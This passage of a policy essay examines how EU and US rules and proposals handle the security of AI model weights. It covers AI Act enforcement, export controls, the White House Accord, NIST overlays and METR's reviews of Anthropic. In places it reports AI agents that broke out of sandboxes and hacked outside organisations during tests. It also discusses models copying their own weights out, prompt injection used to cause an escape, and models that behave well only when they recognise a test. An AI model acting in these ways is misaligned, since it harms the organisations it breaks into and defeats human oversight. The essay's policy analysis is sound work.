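The AI Office can probably check whether a provider has the basic protections in the Code. An inspector with access to the servers could find an unregistered copy or a badly configured sandbox. Deciding whether the same company could withstand an attack by a state is much harder, and the AI Office would need help from national agencies. The regulation on evaluations also does not mention staged attacks like those at American nuclear plants.

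### The investigations and the research exemption

The Commission first used its new powers in early September 2026. It asked several leading developers, which it didn't name, how they keep people or other AI systems from stealing a model, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). It also asked about their physical security and the access they give outside evaluators.

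In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. OpenAI's case concerns the Hugging Face break-in, and Anthropic's concerns a Claude model that gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) recounts that both companies had voluntarily given the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

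Formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or slip to January, according to unnamed people who spoke to Bloomberg (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission officially says it has only requested information and is assessing the replies. Neither company is known to have lost any weights in these incidents.

Some lawyers doubt that the AI Act applies to the two incidents, because both happened during internal tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used only for research or prototyping at that stage. On this reading, a company whose agents hack someone may have broken other laws, but not the AI Act.

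The text also supports the opposing argument. Article 55 requires providers to assess risks that may come from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. Recital 114 calls for evaluations "in particular prior to its first placing on the market", which would make little sense if everything before that date were exempt. People familiar with the European Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

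Article 2(8) does keep "testing in real world conditions" within the Act's scope. The Commission could argue that this applies because the agents ended up on real companies' servers, but the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside the laboratory, and nobody planned for the agents to reach those servers.

The answer may depend on the model. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when OpenAI ran its tests, the exemption for work done before a model is released on the market shouldn't cover the agents that used it. OpenAI has a much better defence for the unreleased research model behind most of the agents. Courts are also usually reluctant to uphold large fines where the law is unclear.

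The same dispute affects protection against theft. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, Article 55 doesn't require a company to guard a new model's weights until release, and never requires it to guard a model that it keeps for its own research. Signatories of the Code have promised to protect their models during development too, but the Commission can fine a company only for violating the Act. A thief would have a strong reason to steal a model before release, when it is furthest ahead of anything on the market.

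## US federal measures: weights as a national security asset

While the EU requires developers to guard their models, the US federal government has concentrated on who may receive or use an American model, especially abroad. Its measures come mostly from export control and national security policy, where officials treat advanced AI as valuable technology that adversaries want. These measures can restrain foreign customers and partners, who have reason to obey American rules, but they do much less to stop spies. Federal officials have hardly addressed the risk that a model could copy its own weights out of its developer's control.

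| Date | Measure | What it covers | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Export control 4E091 | Sending the weights of large closed models abroad | The government decided not to enforce it |
| Since August 2025 | NIST's control overlays | Security controls for AI systems, including weights | NIST lists no draft overlay |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order on advanced AI | Voluntary government access to models before release | Agencies reportedly finished the detailed framework in August but haven't published it |
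| June 12, 2026 | Directive to Anthropic | Use of two Claude models by foreign nationals | The Commerce Department ended it on June 30 |
| September 29, 2026 | White House Accord | Internal controls, auditors and board oversight | Voluntary, with the first deadlines on December 31 |

### An export licence for a file

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a rule that put model weights under export control. The rule also expanded controls on advanced chips and set new security requirements for storing them, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* explains. Weights got their own entry, 4E091, on the list of controlled items. The Federal Register summary limits the entry to "certain advanced closed-weight dual-use AI models", where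 "dual-use" means having both civilian and military uses.

The entry applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ calculations a second and is busy 40 percent of the time would need about 8,000 years to do that many, while 30,000 such chips would need a little over three months.

A fixed number like this is fairly easy to check, but it goes out of date. If better algorithms kept halving the computing power needed about every eight months, as they did until 2023, matching the capability of a model that took 10²⁶ calculations in January 2025 would take an eighth as many two years later. The new model would be far below the threshold, and its developer could export it without a licence.

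The control did not apply to published weights. A developer therefore needed permission to send unpublished weights to a single company in India, but could post the same weights publicly without it.

*BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI* describes a licence exception that let developers send controlled weights to companies headquartered in allied and partner countries, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, so the London office of a Chinese company would not have qualified.

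The rule's security conditions came closest to a federal standard for protecting weights. They mainly covered data centres that housed advanced chips, but a running model's weights are held in the memory of those chips, so securing the building and its network also protects the weights. According to BIS, exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule and a year to comply with three paragraphs of the detailed requirements.

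Shortly before the main requirements were due to apply on May 15, 2025, the Trump administration's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officers not to enforce it and promised a replacement. So in practice, no developer ever had to get a licence under 4E091.

Even if enforced, 4E091 would have done little to stop theft directly, because thieves would have ignored the licence requirement. It would have led law-abiding companies to keep fewer copies of their weights abroad and to store those copies in better-protected places. That would have helped somewhat, since each copy is another target. But most of the leading American developers' computers are in the United States, where the rule would not have required anyone to protect the weights.

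### The June 2026 order: a preview for the government

The next major measure was about hacking ability. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* is an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos. One of its aims is to protect American intellectual property "from exploitation and theft by adversaries". It never mentions weights. It gave agencies 60 days to set up a process that works like this:

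1. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA develop a classified method for measuring how good a model is at hacking.
2. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model has to be to count as a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is working on qualifies.
4. If the model qualifies, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
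5. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure can prepare early.

Every step by the developer is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no licensing requirement for new models.

Measuring ability is better than counting calculations, because a model that learns to hack with less computing power still qualifies. However, an outsider can't tell where the threshold is. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the order leaves agencies wide discretion over the benchmarks, the capabilities that trigger a designation and the kinds of system they may review.

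Giving this decision to the NSA makes sense because few organisations know more about how states break into computers. But the NSA also breaks into foreign computers, so it has its own interest in what a model that is good at hacking can do. A civilian agency would have less of a conflict of interest. The obvious candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that tests AI models, but the order doesn't name it, and NIST's director is only one of the officials the agencies have to consult.

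CAISI has a separate role under agreements that the government reached with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that the companies agreed to share early versions of their models and that CAISI leads the evaluations, which cover capabilities and security before public release. Testing a model's security, for example by checking whether a user can trick it into giving dangerous answers, doesn't show how well the developer protects the model's weights.

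Early access also creates a security problem. The order requires "appropriate" protection against hackers and insiders but doesn't specify a level. It also doesn't specify whether the government receives a copy of the weights or can only query the model. A copy would be much riskier, because it would give foreign intelligence services another complete model to steal.

The agencies reportedly resolved some of this in early August, when the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies about a detailed framework, which the government did not publish. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, cites reports that submitted models would stay in high-security environments during the 30-day review, with detailed logs of who used them. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models", and Nolan takes "employees" to include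 the developer's own staff.

If Nolan is right, this is the closest any federal measure comes to a rule against diversion. A company's leaders could not freely use a powerful new model for their own research while the government was examining it, and an inspector could check the log. But the limit would last at most 30 days and apply only to companies that had volunteered. It could also do some harm if it kept out the researchers who look for signs of misalignment, because their findings are most useful in the weeks before release.

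### Eighteen days without Fable

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement, the administration forced two Anthropic models off the market. Anthropic had released both on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 was mostly restricted to vetted organisations, DW reports. On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive to suspend all access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

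The stated reason was national security. Anthropic said it had received no specific details of the concern, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). A US official confirmed to reporters that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, which Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called unprecedented.

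Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The Commerce Department ended the directive on June 30, according to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Directive to suspend access to Anthropic models Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5.

The directive restricted the use of a model but not the possession of its weights. Anthropic kept all its copies on the same machines, behind the same defences. The underlying legal idea is older than AI. US export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country.

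The directive was also much stricter than 4E091 about who counted as a risk. Under the 2025 exception, a British company could have received a complete set of weights, but in June 2026 the directive barred a British engineer employed by Anthropic in San Francisco from querying Fable.

Nationality is a poor guide to who might steal a model. A foreign intelligence service can recruit an American, and a hacker using a stolen password appears to be its owner. A ban on foreign employees could also exclude people who test the models for dangerous behaviour or maintain their defences. A short suspension probably does little lasting damage, but a permanent ban would leave some developers short of safety and security staff.

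Still, the directive did work as an emergency stop. Within a day or so of the government's letter, nobody could use the models. This was possible because only one company had the weights. If someone had stolen Fable's weights on June 10, the thief could have kept using the model, and if Anthropic had published them, Commerce could not have suspended access. Any government that wants to be able to recall a model, including the EU with its market withdrawals, depends on the developer to keep the weights secure.

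Much of the criticism was about procedure. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). The company had a commercial interest in this position, but the point is sound, because a developer can't fix a problem without knowing what it is, and other developers can't avoid repeating it.

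Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the directive an escalation and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality. Such checks would affect customers everywhere and require companies to collect identity documents that a hacker could steal.

A defender of the directive can answer that a government sometimes has to act before it can explain why. If officials had learned from a secret source that a hostile intelligence service was about to exploit one of the models, publishing the reason might have exposed the source. This argument justifies a few days of silence better than permanent silence. The European Commission's similar emergency power is at least based on a published regulation.

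The order's clause against creating a licensing system didn't prevent any of this, because it limits only what agencies may do under that part of the order. The Commerce Department kept its existing export powers. A developer deciding whether to join the voluntary preview now knows that the government can remove a model from the market anyway, which makes refusing less attractive.

### NIST's unfinished controls

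The federal project that deals most directly with protecting weights is NIST's work on "overlays" for SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls that the SL5 draft supplements. The catalogue is long and general, so an overlay selects the controls that suit a particular kind of system and explains how to apply them there. An overlay for weights might take the general control on access to sensitive files and specify who may read a complete weights file, and with whose approval.

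NIST began an overlay project for AI in 2025 under the name COSAiS. It is now COSIS, for "Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems", because an executive order of September 29, 2026 told federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists weights among the components that the overlays will protect, next to training data and configuration settings. There will be five overlays:

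- using and adapting generative AI, such as a chatbot
- using and adjusting predictive AI
- using a single AI agent
- using several agents together
- security controls for AI developers

The last matters most to the leading companies because they hold the original weights. The other four are mainly for organisations that use AI, although a company that adjusts a model may have its own weights to guard.

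NIST wants the overlays to protect confidentiality, integrity and availability, the three standard aims of computer security. Theft of weights is a loss of confidentiality, while the altered model at Prime Intellect was a loss of integrity. A model that copied itself out would also breach confidentiality, so a developer overlay could cover self-exfiltration under that existing aim. The overlay would have to treat the model as a possible intruder, and NIST's project page doesn't make clear whether it will. Diversion is outside all three aims, because a company that misuses its own model may still keep it confidential, intact and available.

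NIST has made slow progress on the overlays. It published a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline of the predictive AI overlay in January 2026. Its project page, updated on October 20, 2026, lists no draft of any overlay, including the one for developers. Over the same months, OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes and several American companies reported large-scale distillation.

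NIST consults widely, which may improve the eventual overlays. They will be guidelines, so a private developer can ignore them unless a law, a contract or a customer requires them. Government contracts are most likely to make them binding, since federal agencies already have to apply SP 800-53 to their own systems and could ask suppliers to do the same. Voluntary IAEA guidance on guarding nuclear material became binding in much the same way, through supply agreements.

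### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI. The document takes up two pages, one of them for signatures, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company training or deploying leading models should have four layers of control:

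1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep it from hacking
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure someone fixes the problems

None of the four commitments requires a company to protect its weights from theft. The first comes closest, with companies promising to ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*. That promise covers a model that breaks into the storage system for its own weights, but not a foreign spy who breaks into the same system, because it applies only to what models do.

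The Accord's focus is therefore almost the opposite of the 2025 export rule's. BIS wanted to keep weights from foreigners and did not consider that a model might move them itself. The Accord's signatories, writing just after a summer of runaway test agents, addressed that danger but not theft. An auditor who followed the Accord literally could approve a company whose models behaved perfectly but whose weights were on a badly protected server.

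In early December, the administration's AI task force and the companies agreed on some dates, which the original document had not given. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31, 2026, each company should form its internal team, hire its auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a first meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

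Hiring an auditor is easier than completing an audit, and Stan points out that the auditors' work has no set date. The companies also write the minimum standards that the auditors will use. A sensible company would include weight security in its roadmap, but a roadmap without it would still meet the deadline. The task force would be well placed to ask for weight security because its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, whose agencies track the foreign services most likely to attempt a theft.

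The Accord has no enforcement mechanism. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the models are so complex that it is very hard for an outsider to get into them. Complexity is a weak reason not to check who can read a model's weight files, since security auditors check file access every day in banks and hospitals, though it is a reason to doubt a quick outside check of whether the model is aligned.

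Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the agreement as a start, and the companies promised to meet regularly to develop common standards. The text states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Critics want legislation now, and Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, argued that the risks will fall only with legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers.

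The internal team is probably the Accord's weakest layer, because managers can overrule it. Duball also notes that on the day of the signing, the *New York Times* reported from company emails that OpenAI had disregarded staff concerns about security months before the Hugging Face break-in. A board committee that received reports directly from such a team might have heard about those concerns earlier. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, observes that the companies had already adopted several of the recommended practices and that existing guardrails don't always work.

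### Reasons for secrecy, and its limits

The government has good reasons to keep part of this system secret. One is to protect developers' intellectual property, for which the June order requires confidentiality and nondisclosure. A company would be foolish to hand over an unreleased model if a competitor could learn about it from a public report.

The order doesn't explain why the benchmarks are classified, but three reasons seem likely. A realistic test of hacking ability may use unpatched software flaws, and publishing it would reveal those flaws to criminals. A developer that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. A list of the models that passed would show foreign intelligence services which weights were most worth stealing.

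These reasons support keeping the test secret better than they support keeping the procedure secret. In the nuclear field, the details of the design basis threat are usually secret, but anyone can look up how much plutonium puts a site in the strictest category. The government could similarly publish who may see a submitted model, what security level applies to it, how long a review lasts and how a developer can object, without revealing any test questions.

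In September, a coalition of advocates urged the president, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), to release the framework and develop it openly. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, also criticises the administration for declining to publish it. Neither group is a neutral observer of this president, but the smaller AI companies that Nolan describes have the same complaint for practical reasons. Developers of open-weight models don't know whether they can submit them, and some fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

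Secrecy also makes it hard to assess how well the government itself protects weights. Outsiders can't tell whether the framework requires SL3, SL4 or no particular level for a model under review, or who would have to report a leak from a government site. Congress could examine this in closed session, as it does with intelligence programmes, but the order doesn't provide for that.

### A model is not a foreign national

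Federal measures are usually designed for dangers posed by people or countries. The June order requires the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including people who employ AI agents to take data unlawfully. This is useful against criminals, but much less so when the agents choose the target themselves and nobody asked them to attack it, as in OpenAI's July tests.

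If a model sent its weights to a rented server in another country, a controlled item might have left the United States, but it is similarly unclear who would count as the exporter under export law. A court might hold the developer responsible, or it might treat the developer as the victim, as it would if a burglar had taken the file.

This gap matters even to an official who cares only about foreign adversaries. A model that escapes has to run on a server, and the server's owner, or anyone who hacks the server, can copy its weights and remove its refusals. A foreign intelligence service could also try to cause the escape by hiding instructions in a web page or software package that the model reads during its work. The model might then find a way past defences that the service's own hackers couldn't break. None of the export licence, the nationality check and the 30-day preview would stop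 that attack.

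## Who should set weight-security standards and who should check them

No American body is responsible for weight security as a whole. Developers choose their own level of protection, a few states receive some of the incident reports, and NIST has yet to publish a draft of its controls. The Commerce Department can stop people from using a model but doesn't inspect how the developer guards it. The job is easier to assign after splitting it into six tasks:

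1. Describe the attacker, including how much money, skill and inside help the protection must withstand, and whether the model itself counts as one.
2. Decide which models need which level of protection, based on what they can do.
3. Write the controls, such as rules on encryption, approvals and outgoing data.
4. Test the controls by inspecting them and by trying to break through.
5. Receive incident reports and warn other developers.
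6. Order repairs, and keep the developer from using a model until it has made them.

Describing an attacker requires secret intelligence, choosing a security level requires people who understand AI, and ordering repairs requires legal power. A body that does one of these tasks well may be unable to do another.

### Six candidates

The ratings below are rough judgements about the United States in late 2026. "Independence" means independence from the developers and from any other interest in the result.

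| Candidate | Secret threat knowledge | AI expertise | Independence | Legal power | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence and cyber agencies | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Civilian standards body | Low | Medium | High | Low | High |
| Safety regulator | Medium | Low at first | High | High | Medium |
| Private auditors | Low | High at the best | Low | None | Medium |
| Industry group | Medium | High | Low | None | Medium |
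| International inspectorate | Low | Low at first | High | Low | Medium |

The NSA and similar agencies watch foreign hackers and know which methods work, so they are the obvious choice to describe the attacker. But they have no general power to make a private company fix its network. They also want capable models for their own work, and they publish little about how they make decisions. Nolan quotes Representative Lori Trahan, who argues that AI governance "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned".

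NIST drafts its standards in public and takes comments from anyone, but its guidelines are not binding by themselves. Its testing centre, CAISI, is also small. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) puts CAISI's budget at $15 million and calls for at least $100 million a year. A budget of $100 million would be a tenth of what the strongest attacker RAND describes can spend on a single operation.

The United States has no safety regulator for AI, so the table assumes one with powers like those of the NRC or the EU's AI Office. This regulator would have to recruit many of its experts from the companies it regulates. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, considers such a revolving door close to unavoidable, so rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods matter.

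Some private auditors know AI very well, but the developer usually chooses them, pays them and decides what they may see. Even METR, a non-profit evaluation group, can examine a developer only with that developer's consent. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of which had agreed to take part.

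The SL5 Task Force is the best example of an industry group. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* lists staff from AI companies, data centres and chip makers among the group's members, along with national security officials. The task force published a draft standard a year after its founding, faster than NIST has managed. The drawback is that companies help write rules they would have to pay to follow.

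An international inspectorate would not depend on any one company, but governments would hesitate to share intelligence with it, and it would have only the powers they agreed to.

Staff vetting is the clearest example of work that industry can't complete alone. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited". Under their draft, a company has employees fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US security clearances and repeats the checks every 13 to 18 months. For the most sensitive posts, it also interviews references. But it may use only sources that private employers can lawfully access, so it can't search intelligence files for a recruit's foreign contacts. They suggest that companies may need classified contracts, information from the government or new legal powers. The government would therefore probably have to help with vetting even if companies ran everything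 else.

### What the federal proposals would change

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a Washington non-profit, wants the federal government to set the standards and do most of the checking. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A regulator would set minimum standards for their safety frameworks. ARI argues that this is needed because the state laws make companies publish frameworks without ensuring that the frameworks are adequate.

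ARI distinguishes between compliance (whether a developer follows its own framework) and adequacy (whether that framework meets the federal minimum). A company that promised only SL2 for a very dangerous model, and delivered it, would be compliant, but its framework might be inadequate. ARI would let private verifiers check only compliance, because judgements about adequacy shape public policy.

Government examiners would do all the checking at first, in standing teams modelled on those the Federal Reserve uses to supervise the largest banks. If enough competent private verifiers appeared, one government examiner and one verifier chosen by the developer would check each type of risk. Later, each developer might have two verifiers, one assigned by the government. Developers would pay into a fund run by the regulator instead of paying verifiers directly, and a cap would limit the share of a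 verifier's revenue from any one developer.

However, ARI's list of risks that frameworks would have to cover surprisingly omits theft by a spy. The five listed risks are biological, nuclear and similar weapons, hacking, automated AI research, manipulation, and autonomy, which includes misalignment and would cover a model that copied itself out. The regulator should either add theft to the list or treat weight security as a necessary protection against the other five risks, since a thief who runs the model elsewhere escapes most of the safeguards that the examiners have checked.

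OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law, which Khan reprints with comments, covers weight security in one sentence, under which companies should use "cybersecurity and insider-threat protections" for unreleased weights. It doesn't specify which attackers those protections should stop or what level of security they should meet. Under a separate item, companies would report unauthorized access to sensitive weights. Assessors certified by CAISI would also review developers' security periodically.

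OpenAI would also require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, arguing that the government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Khan objects that liability after a catastrophe doesn't undo it. Liability doesn't undo the theft of model weights either.

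Khan also questions whether certified private assessors are needed. They are useful where officials have more systems than they can examine, but there are only about five leading developers, so the government could assess them directly, perhaps sooner and with more independence. This argument is especially strong for weight security, because testing a defence against spies requires information that the government won't readily share with a private firm. Khan's other warning is that if Congress overrode state laws before the federal system worked, neither would protect anyone. Illinois's new duty to guard weights, for instance, could disappear years before a federal duty was ready.

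Sexton, of the think tank Third Way, wants vetting before release to be mandatory for AI models, as it is for cars and medicines. Either CAISI or licensed private verifiers would do the vetting. Sexton's main example is the June directive against Claude Fable 5. According to Sexton, it came about because another company found a way around Fable's guardrails and alerted officials who had taken no part in the earlier safety tests, not because of a systematic evaluation. Sexton fears that such decisions depend on a company's relations with the White House.

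Private verifiers are also central to the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July 2026. According to Sexton, a verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model, even during development. Sexton objects that nobody would have to decide before each release whether to block it. But for weight security, the power to act during development is more important, because a thief can take a model long before its release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes a leaked draft bill from Anthropic as a variation on this Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others.

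Under ARI's proposal, an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a judge to extend it. This is a good protection against arbitrary orders. But no emergency order can recall a stolen copy, so the ordinary power to make a developer fix a weakness before anyone exploits it is more valuable.

### A government effort to reach SL5

Sella Nevo, who worked on RAND's 2024 study, wants the government to help build the defences. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies left alone will spend too little on security because most of the harm from a break-in falls on others. If a foreign state plants a hidden flaw in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits don't suffer in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

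Nevo divides the work among agencies. The NSA and CISA would share their methods for finding flaws in large bodies of code. CISA would design background checks with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency. These checks might require changes to employment law, for which nuclear regulation offers a precedent. The departments of defence and energy would build pilot data centres, then full SL5 ones, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. The pilot sites could also house a model in an emergency, if it proved after training to be too dangerous to leave where it was.

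The plan's most distinctive element is the testing. Every quarter, teams led by the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' passwords. Commercial testers can't do this. For five developers, quarterly tests would mean 20 exercises a year. A staff of 100 specialists, the size of one routine state operation on RAND's scale, could then give each exercise

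100 person-years ÷ 20 exercises = 5 person-years,

or a twentieth of what a real attacker might spend. The agencies might also hold back their best methods, because using a secret flaw in a test reveals it to the company. A developer that passed would know that it had stopped a good attack, but not that it could stop the best one.

Nevo wants to create the option of SL5 without requiring companies to use it. This lets agencies start before Congress agrees on a law. But Nevo's plan doesn't give anyone the job of deciding when a model must move to a shelter.

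### What METR learned from evidence the public can't see

METR's reviews of Anthropic give some idea of what a private checker can achieve. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page assessment of the dangers from its models. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company rated the risk from misaligned models as "low", up from "very low".

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that rating for METR. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the document and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the low risk, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would stop them. They also weren't confident that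 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to believe that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public version might have accepted the same rating for the wrong reason. That mistake could be serious, because a risk that is low due to a model's limited ability may rise with the next model, while one that is low due to good controls is more likely to stay low.

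This review was about safety, but it also bears on weight security. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security with sandboxing in its misalignment chapter, as one of the ways to block a model that misbehaves. An outside check of access logs and staged attacks might similarly show that a company's weights were secure for a different reason than it had claimed, or were not secure at all.

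A later review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, was based on more access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic recommends roughly SL4 for the industry once models can automate such research, so misjudging this ability could also leave the weights with too little protection. In its original review of the February report on the same subject, METR (2026) had concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk.

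Preparing for an outside check can uncover incidents that a company's own search missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test records and found three cases in which Claude had broken into real systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that in August, while collecting material for METR, staff found another set of records that contained a fourth break-in. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

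For the October review, Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed any passage, although it did neither. Anthropic later announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto this team's conclusions. It can still require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR may disclose that a removal took place and whether its findings depended on the missing information. A weight-security inspector could use the same rule, since the public needs to know when a conclusion rests on evidence it can't see.

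In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can take back any authority METR has over it. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them, ties that might require an accountant to withdraw from an audit.

The hardest criticism to answer is that METR lacks authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, can't dismiss the people who check it. Anthropic's own trust can demand an outside audit of the risk reports, but it had not done so when The Next Web published *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Still, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times, so its lack of authority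 hasn't made it useless. It can find and report a problem, but a government would have to order Anthropic to fix it.

### One body or two

A government could put safety and weight security under the same body or different ones. ARI leaves this open, saying that a single authority, such as the Commerce Department, or several agencies could do the work.

One reason to have two bodies is that the work requires different skills. A career counterintelligence officer may not know how to tell whether a model is hiding its abilities, and a specialist in testing models may never have tested a building's security by trying to break in.

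Secrecy is another reason to have separate bodies handle security and safety. Safety findings are most useful when they are public, because other researchers can dispute them, but a list of vulnerabilities in a developer's network has to stay secret at least until the developer has fixed them. If one body handles both, its security staff may want to classify everything, which would keep the safety findings from outside researchers.

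Weight-security checks can also go ahead without agreement about safety. METR and Anthropic can argue for months over whether the evidence rules out misalignment, but an inspector can find out in an afternoon whether an employee acting alone can export the weights. Politicians who think talk of misaligned AI is exaggerated still want to keep American models from foreign spies. If one law covered both subjects, a dispute over safety could delay protections that nearly everyone supports.

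The main argument for one body, rather than separate security and safety agencies, is that the intruder may be the model itself. Separate agencies could easily repeat, on a national scale, the poor coordination between OpenAI's teams in July. If a copy of the weights turned up on a foreign server, the security agency might look for a hacker while the safety agency waited for proof that the model had acted by itself. A single place to report the loss would avoid a dispute over which agency should investigate.

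A single body would also have to weigh the two aims when they conflict, as the NRC does. A separate security agency would be blamed if weights were stolen after a researcher's visit, but not if a model's deception went unnoticed because the researcher never had the chance to discover it.

It therefore seems best to divide the specialist work among several bodies and give one of them the final decision. Intelligence agencies could describe the attackers and stage the hardest tests, and NIST could write the controls with industry. A civilian regulator would decide which security level each model needs, receive all incident reports and order repairs. It would need staff with security clearances and a duty to publish its safety findings. This would give one regulator a great deal of power, and Sexton has reason to worry about political interference, so developers should be able to appeal to a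 court, as they could under ARI's plan.

### When safety researchers need the weights

Suppose an outside team suspects that a new model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The team wants to record the model's internal activity while it answers and look for signs of that recognition. If the model has 100 layers, and each layer produces 16,000 numbers of two bytes for every token, the record for one token takes up

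100 × 16,000 × 2 bytes = 3.2 megabytes.

Under a cap of 1.4 gigabytes a day, as in the example for the SL5 draft, the team could take records for about 440 tokens, roughly a page of text, out of the building each day. At that rate, removing the data for a study of a million tokens would take more than six years.

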